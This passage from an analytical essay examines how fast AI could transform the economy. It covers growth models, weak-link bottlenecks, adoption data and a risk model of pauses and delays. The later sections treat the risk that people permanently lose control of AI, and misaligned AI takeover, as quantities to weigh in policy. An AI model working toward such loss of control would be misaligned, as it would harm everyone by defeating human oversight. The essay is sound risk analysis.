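Faster progress could also shorten economic takeoff by making early AI not worth installing. Davidson calls this the "sonic boom" argument, because an aircraft flying faster than sound arrives before its noise, which then comes all at once.

An economy typically takes decades to reorganize work so that AI can do part of a job. If much better AI is due next year, a firm may prefer to wait for a system that can do the whole job. If firms wait, AI has little economic effect at first and a large one soon afterwards.

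Suppose four generations of AI can do 20%, 50%, 75% and 95% of tasks, and the first appears in year 0. Each firm takes one to three years to install a generation, with finishing times spread evenly across that range. Firms install every generation if they arrive four years apart, but wait for the last if they arrive one year apart. The last row of the table keeps the one-year gap but assumes that laws, resistance and caution make installation take between 5 and 15 years.

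| Progress and installation | Last generation appears | AI is doing 20% of tasks | AI is doing 95% of tasks | Economic takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New AI every 4 years, quick installation | Year 12 | Year 3 | Year 15 | 12 years |
| New AI every year, quick installation | Year 3 | Year 4.4 | Year 6 | 1.6 years |
| New AI every year, slow installation | Year 3 | Year 10.1 | Year 18 | 7.9 years |

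With quick installation, faster progress makes economic takeoff start more than a year later and end nine years sooner. But once firms are waiting, speeding up AI even more doesn't shorten takeoff further. If a new generation appeared every six months, AI would reach both 20% and 95% of tasks 18 months sooner in the last two rows, but the time firms need to install the final generation would still determine how long takeoff lasts.

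Effort spent installing early AI often isn't wasted, though the argument also assumes that it is. A company that has organized its records and connected its software to one model can usually switch to the next with little extra work, so it has less reason to wait. Staff can also start using a chatbot without any reorganization. Waiting makes most sense when a firm would have to redesign jobs around what one generation of AI can't do.

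### Growth in Epoch's GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) introduced a model of how investment in AI leads to economic output. Spending on chips and on hardware and software research increases effective compute. Some of this compute trains AI, and more training lets AI do more kinds of tasks. The rest runs AI workers, which produce output together with people, equipment and natural resources. Part of that output pays for more AI. The model assumes that a single planner chooses how much to invest to maximize people's consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less.

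World output has recently grown by about 3% a year. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes a model whose default run shows that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth passes 30% a year, the paper's threshold for explosive growth, when AI can do roughly 50% to 70% of tasks. At 30% growth, output doubles about every 2.6 years. Potlogea and Ho don't believe the model's dates, though, and consider its forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

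Potlogea and Ho then added three obstacles. AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much AI will be able to automate, and workers can't move to other tasks when AI takes over their own. With all three, growth was 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks and still became explosive around full automation. The first two together reduced initial investment in AI from 24% of world output to about 15%.

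This suggests that growth is steeper when investment is higher, but the obstacles also changed what displaced workers do. Potlogea and Ho don't describe any run that changes only the pace of AI progress. The model's technical paper, *GATE* (2025), explains that a smaller effective FLOP gap makes automation more abrupt. As in Davidson's model, a smaller gap describes a different technology, so this result doesn't show what would happen if developers hurried.

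GATE also can't show whether slow deployment would cancel the effect of faster AI, because it leaves out the time new technologies take to spread. Epoch AI also assumes that AI can replace people in any task without needing robots. Because of these two assumptions, faster progress in capability reaches the modeled economy with little delay. But the model also leaves out improvements in other technologies, which would make growth faster.

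Epoch AI warns that the model's numbers are much less reliable than its general patterns. In the clearest example, the model's planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, 50 times the $500 billion promised for OpenAI's Stargate project. Potlogea and Ho took this partly as evidence that the world was investing too little, but they couldn't fully explain the difference.

### Weak links

The economist Charles Jones, whose 1995 equation many models of software progress use, expects the tasks that AI can't do, which he calls weak links, to hold back growth. An architect who can design a thousand houses a day doesn't increase the number of new houses unless there are also more builders. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that growth won't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of these tasks.

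A formula from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose machines can suddenly do some tasks in unlimited amounts, and nothing else changes:

output after / output before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of the economy's income that previously paid for those tasks, and σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, and GATE's default setting is equivalent to about 0.61. The table applies Jones and Tonetti's formula to both values.

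| Tasks that machines do in unlimited amounts | Share of the economy | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 times | 1.03 times |
| Half of all paid work | 33% | 1.2 times | 1.9 times |
| Everything except 5% | 95% | 3.6 times | About 100 times |

Jones and Tonetti use the middle row to represent the automation of all cognitive work. With their value of σ, even unlimited cognitive work raises output by less than a fifth. The two values of σ give similar results for software, but the results differ by a factor of almost 30 when machines do nearly everything. Much of the disagreement about explosive growth is therefore about σ, which economists have had to estimate from economies with far less automation.

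The formula also leaves out what workers replaced by machines could produce in other jobs. If the half of the workforce that did cognitive work moved to the remaining jobs and did them equally well, output would be about 1.5 times its old level instead of 1.2. That is a large one-time gain, but far short of explosive growth.

### Two speeds of automation

To study growth over time, Jones and Tonetti built a second model in which new ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. In the slower of two runs, machines improve at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, as in American private business since 1950. In the faster run, the difference is 9.5 points, as in the computer industry.

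In the slower run, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been with steady growth. In the faster run, growth starts at 4.2% and nears 10% by 2040. It becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Faster progress therefore makes the acceleration much shorter in this model, but it still lasts about 40 years.

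The difference comes from how quickly machines take over tasks. Jones and Tonetti approximate the strength of the feedback as:

feedback = (growth in people's productivity + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth of output

The automation rate is how fast the share of tasks done by people shrinks. At the start, it is 1.7% a year in the slower run and 4% in the faster one. With σ at 0.3, people's productivity rising by 0.5% a year and output by 3%, the feedback is:

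slower run: (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7) / 3 ≈ 1

faster run: (0.5 + 1.43 × 4) / 3 ≈ 2

Growth explodes if the feedback is above 1, and a more exact calculation gives 0.95 for the slower run. Faster AI progress could therefore determine whether an explosive takeoff happens at all, as well as how long it lasts.

The measurements behind these figures are weak. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how automated each task was in different years. They call this measurement "heroic". If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT judged, their lower bound on the advantage of machines in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The paper is also preliminary, and they warn that its numbers may change.

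### Robots, factories and power

Many of the tasks that remain after AI masters cognitive work are physical. Jones and Tonetti give the examples of rewiring an old building and looking after a confused dementia patient through the night. Machines could eventually do such work, but somebody would have to build the machines, the factories that make them and the power stations that run them.

Suppose the world needs a billion robots. If factories make 10 million in the first year and double their production every year, they need almost seven years to make enough. If AI able to control the robots arrives two years sooner, the factories can start and finish two years sooner, but the build-up still takes almost seven years. It becomes shorter only if better AI also helps people build factories faster, or if the factories already exist when the AI arrives.

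Weak links don't slow every effect of AI. Jones points out that damaging one link can do great harm, so a hacker could use AI that is superhuman only at programming to attack the financial system. Impact takeoff could therefore be much faster for some dangers than for economic output.

### The case for a faster economic takeoff

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a very different result from Jones and Tonetti. Their model has two feedback loops. Better technology in one field of research helps the others, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over tasks quickly enough.

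Combining the loops matters because, as Tadepalli found, software may not be able to sustain its own acceleration without more chips or researchers. A growing economy could pay for both, but the money arrives only as fast as firms put AI to work, so slow deployment would weaken the economic loop.

Jones and Tonetti also include a feedback loop, in which automation speeds up research and output funds it. But they base the speed of automation on the past, while Davidson and colleagues base their simulation on recent AI. In both models, faster automation makes explosive growth more likely. The open question is whether AI can spread through the rest of the economy anywhere near as quickly as it has improved at software.

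Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to weak links. Other critics think Jones starts automation too late. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts growth in 2040 at 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, but predicts at least 30% because of earlier automation. Earlier automation doesn't necessarily mean a shorter takeoff, since growth could start rising sooner without rising any faster.

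### Very early AGI and a slow-changing world

Some people expect AGI within a few years but think it will take a very long time to transform the world. Ajeya Cotra writes in an essay for Planned Obsolescence that she suspects many people who don't worry much about AI risk hold this view. She proposes measuring takeoff by how much physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft, would advance in one calendar year, counted in years of progress at the pace of human researchers.

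She imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in these fields. In a fast takeoff, AI improves its own software for some months while physical technology changes little. Then, within months or even days, it produces technology that would have taken people centuries. In a slow takeoff, AI can keep accelerating only if machines also automate the physical production that AI depends on. Progress in physical technology therefore speeds up before AI can do all the science, and the world still becomes unrecognizable within years.

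Cotra adds that people who expect a slower takeoff should probably also expect the automated scientist to arrive later. Very early AGI therefore fits poorly with very slow physical change. If AI research needs many more factories, power stations and experiments, those needs should delay AGI too. Otherwise, AGI could soon do an enormous amount of research on removing the physical limits.

Her argument doesn't rule out AGI arriving soon and decades of ordinary growth following it. AGI might need only data centres, while the wider economy needs billions of new machines and permission to use them. Someone could also use "AGI" to mean a fairly weak system. But anyone who expects both has to explain why AI that can do all of science would help so little with building machines or making them cheaper.

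### Evidence on the lag in 2026

Software is a good place to look for a lag, because AI is unusually good at coding and a finished program needs no factory. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI had increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads hadn't risen to match.

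Weak links could explain this, because someone still has to decide what to build, test it and approve it. With σ at 0.3, a 180% increase in coding gives 30% more releases if coding is about half the cost of a release and the other work hasn't changed. This takes the highest figure for coding activity at face value, so coding's true share of the cost could be different. The downloads suggest another limit, since people don't have more time to try new programs when developers release more of them.

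Large companies show a similar gap. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. That share doesn't measure the size of the effect, so companies that had already gained from AI could be gaining much more without changing it.

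Adoption among all American firms is also rising slowly. The share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, as recent estimates suggest, it quadruples in the same period.

In coding, AI's abilities are already far ahead of its use, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the view that AI is a "normal technology". Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarizes that view as the claim that each round of AI progress will have to wait until people have widely deployed the one before. If so, slow adoption would keep AI's abilities from getting far ahead of its use. The view may hold up better for work that AI can learn only by doing it in the real world, such as running a company, where mistakes are costly and results take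 months to appear.

The 2026 figures don't yet show whether software releases lag behind coding because of a delay or a weak link. If firms just need time to adjust, releases should catch up even if AI stops improving. If testing and approval are the limit, releases will catch up only when AI or better management speeds up that work too. In that case, faster progress in coding would add more unfinished software, but faster progress on the remaining tasks could shorten economic takeoff considerably.

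## Why a longer takeoff does not settle whether faster progress is better

Even if reaching AGI sooner lengthens takeoff, as OpenAI's 2023 footnote claimed, it would still be unclear whether anyone should hurry, because hurrying leaves less time before takeoff. In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, Hadshar and Lintz set out what else would have to be true for hurrying to make sense. A slow takeoff would have to be safer than a fast one, and a month during takeoff would have to be more useful than a month before it, by enough to make up for the months lost. People would also need a way to get through a slow takeoff safely. Hadshar and Lintz said they understood this last condition least well, since it depends mostly on how hard it is to make AI do what its developers intend.

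### Whether a slow takeoff is safer

The main argument for a slow takeoff is that it gives safety research and regulation more time to keep up with AI. Companies and governments might agree to slow down once they can see the danger, but in a fast takeoff they might see it too late. Developers also hope to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, for example by using GPT-5 to align GPT-6. This works best if each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, so it supports steady progress more than a long takeoff. A two-year takeoff in small steps might be safer than a four-year takeoff with one big jump.

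One reader doubted that the method would work beyond human level, because people would then have to test AI with questions they couldn't answer.

A slow takeoff also gives more companies and countries time to build powerful AI. Hadshar and Lintz accept this, but think it is less of a problem if AGI comes soon. A commenter on the essay *Are short timelines actually bad?* tentatively concluded, contrary to Altman, that late AGI with a fast takeoff is safest. Late AGI leaves more time to solve the technical problems, and a fast takeoff shortens the period in which competition can push companies to release unsafe systems. Another commenter replied that a slow takeoff would give clearer warnings, which could lead to better regulation and less pressure to rush. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 give this some support because they followed safety failures, but one company's pause doesn't end the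 competition.

### What a month is worth

Hadshar and Lintz give several reasons why time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. Safety researchers can experiment on very powerful systems instead of guessing how they will behave. Governments tend to regulate in response to events, and they need time to draft and pass laws. The public also has to learn how to use AI and protect itself from it, which is easier once the AI exists.

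But some safety research doesn't need powerful AI. *Are short timelines actually bad?* gives the example of research on how models represent information internally, some of which has used models small enough to run on a laptop. Each result builds on earlier ones, so this work can take years however many people do it. The essay also cites an estimate that the number of technical safety researchers was growing by 28% a year. At that rate, three more years before takeoff would about double the number of researchers in the field when it starts.

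Its author also thought that takeoff had already begun, because models like GPT-3 were capable enough for useful experiments on deception. If so, speeding up AI progress now uses up some of the valuable time that it is supposed to add.

In the earlier calculation from Gan's model, having the Automated Coder 12 months early made takeoff 8.6 months longer. The break-even value of a month during takeoff is then:

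12 / 8.6 ≈ 1.4 months before takeoff

If all months are worth the same, the acceleration loses 3.4 months overall. One of Hadshar and Lintz's readers thought a month during takeoff was worth ten times as much for safety research as an earlier month, because the field had seemed stuck before GPT-3.5. By that estimate, gaining 8.6 months during takeoff would far outweigh losing 12 months before it. Nobody has measured the actual ratio, and it may differ between safety research, lawmaking and public adaptation.

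The timing of the extra months also matters. A commenter on *Are short timelines actually bad?* argued that slowing AI just before it becomes very dangerous is much more valuable than slowing it earlier. In Gan's model, about 7.9 of the 8.6 extra months come while AI is in the lower half of the capability range. The upper half, where Gan puts most of the danger, takes only about three weeks longer.

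Another reader of Hadshar and Lintz's essay compared the chances of survival with and without acceleration. If takeoff is fast whatever companies do and AI is hard to make safe, the reader guessed that speeding up AI would lower the chance of survival from 1% to 0%. If takeoff depends mainly on overhang and AI is easier to make safe, speeding up might raise it from 5% to 50%. If the two cases are equally likely, the average is 25% with acceleration and 3% without. This result depends heavily on the guess that humanity has almost no chance in the first case even without acceleration. If that chance were 60% instead of 1%, going slower would be better.

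### Gan's risk equation

A longer takeoff can be more dangerous than a shorter one, and Gan's work on takeoff shows how. Gan writes the danger at any moment as:

danger per month = (h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt) × e^(−S)

F is again AI's capability, and dF/dt is how fast it rises. h(F) is the danger from using AI of that capability, which continues every month even if nobody improves the AI. k(F) is the danger from each further gain in capability, which arises because nobody yet knows how the stronger AI will behave. S is safety knowledge, which lowers both kinds of danger. Catastrophe here means that people permanently lose control of AI, and its probability is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total danger over takeoff.

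Gan uses the AI Futures Project's figure of a 75% probability of catastrophe for an 18-month takeoff, and places three-quarters of the danger in the last three months. In Gan's model, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of the danger at every later stage, so a year of it reduces later danger to about 36% of what it would otherwise be.

The 8.3% figure comes from another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, that a government cap on risk would lower the probability of catastrophe to about 40%. Gan represents this policy as a 12-month pause during which the supply of chips also stops growing. The total danger without a pause is 1.386. After the pause, it is:

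1.386 × 0.356 + 0.018 = 0.511

The 0.018 is the danger from existing AI during the pause, and a total of 0.511 corresponds to a probability of 40%. This drop in risk is an input to the model, so it can't be evidence that pausing works.

The equation is more useful for comparing other changes. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) adds a policy that moves computing power from customers to safety research without changing the pace of capability research. In the table below, the 75%, 40% and 51% are Gan's figures. The others follow from Gan's equation and settings, but Gan did not publish them.

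| What changes | Active takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 months | 75% |
| 12-month pause, chips frozen until it ends | 18 months | 40% |
| 12-month pause, chips keep growing | 11.2 months | About 52% |
| Customers give up computing power for safety research | 18 months | 51% |
| Automated Coder 12 months early, safety research before takeoff as useful as during it | 26.6 months | About 90% |
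| Automated Coder 12 months early, safety research before takeoff useless | 26.6 months | About 55% |

Pausing development while the chip supply keeps growing shortens active takeoff but also lowers the risk. Researchers have an extra year to learn before development resumes, and they are still about five months ahead when takeoff ends. The accumulated chips add some risk, since freezing the supply would lower the risk by a further 12 percentage points.

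Bringing the Automated Coder forward lengthens takeoff but can make it much more dangerous. AI reaches every level of capability sooner, so if safety research before takeoff is useful, people know less about safety at each level. If that research is useless, the extra months during takeoff are a clear gain.

In this model, the acceleration lowers the risk only if a month of safety research during takeoff is worth more than about 1.9 months beforehand. The simpler calculation gave 1.4 months because it ignored the danger of having powerful AI in use for longer and counted all 8.6 extra months as if researchers had them from the start of takeoff.

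### When delay lowers the risk

Gan finds that delay lowers the risk if safety research is productive enough and the delay comes early enough. At the start of takeoff, existing AI is fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead, so an extra month of learning can make the rest of takeoff much safer. By month 15.9, a pause with ordinary safety research does more harm than good, because the AI already in use is dangerous and little of takeoff is left to benefit from new knowledge. This calculation assumes that after the pause, AI goes through the remaining stages at the same pace as before.

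The result depends even more on how well safety research works. If companies limit capability research to 7.7% of their computing power, takeoff lasts 30 months instead of 18. Gan calculates that this lowers the probability of catastrophe to 47%. But if safety research achieves nothing, the same limit raises the probability by 5.4 percentage points, to about 80%, because AI spends longer at every level of capability. Requiring companies to do their research with AI that is 21 months old would be worse, at about 92%, because this slows progress most when AI is most dangerous.

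If safety research is useless, a shorter takeoff can even be safer. Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start would in that case lower the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, provided that the supply of chips keeps growing. The company waits while its AI is fairly safe and later gets through the dangerous capability levels faster. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk.

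That finding assumes that doubling the pace of progress only doubles the danger per month from new capability gains. Each gain might also be more dangerous when it comes faster, for instance because developers have less time to test new systems. If so, chips that accumulate during a pause could make the takeoff that follows more dangerous, which is the usual worry about overhang.

In Gan's model, the best time to start a 12-month pause is the very beginning of takeoff, even if stronger AI makes safety research three times as productive by the end. Waiting helps noticeably only if half of what researchers learn also becomes obsolete during takeoff. The best start is then month 9.2, which gives a 27% probability of catastrophe, slightly lower than the 30% for an immediate pause. Better research conditions later in takeoff are therefore not enough to make later months more valuable, because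 knowledge gained early reduces risk for more of takeoff.

All these probabilities rest on judgement. Gan notes that one forecasting group estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10% for extreme outcomes. Whether delay helps depends largely on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

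### Rivals and other dangers

A country that slows down alone may give a less careful rival time to catch up. In the two-country model, Gan assumes that the rival gains safety knowledge half as fast as the leader. Capping the leader's monthly risk lowers its own probability of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65% when the rival is ignored, but raises the worldwide probability from 80% to 97% when the rival is included. The leader spends longer at the most dangerous levels of capability, and the rival has time to reach them too.

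If both countries pause for 12 months and continue their safety research, the worldwide probability falls to 27%. A 24-month pause lowers it to 7% if the danger ends everywhere once one country reaches top-expert-dominating AI, perhaps because that country can use its AI to protect the world. If the other country's AI remains dangerous until it also reaches that level, the probability is 79%, almost as high as with no pause. The benefit of a long pause therefore depends heavily on what happens after takeoff, which can't be inferred from the length of takeoff.

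Slower progress also prolongs dangers that better technology could remove. Gan cites work by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner showing that faster technological development can lower total risk if staying at the current level of technology isn't safe. A commenter on *Are short timelines actually bad?* applied similar reasoning to threats unrelated to AI, such as engineered pandemics. If human-level AI could end those threats, delaying it would leave people exposed to them for longer. The commenter thought these threats were much smaller than the risk added by hurrying AI, but would support speeding it up if they turned out to be much larger.
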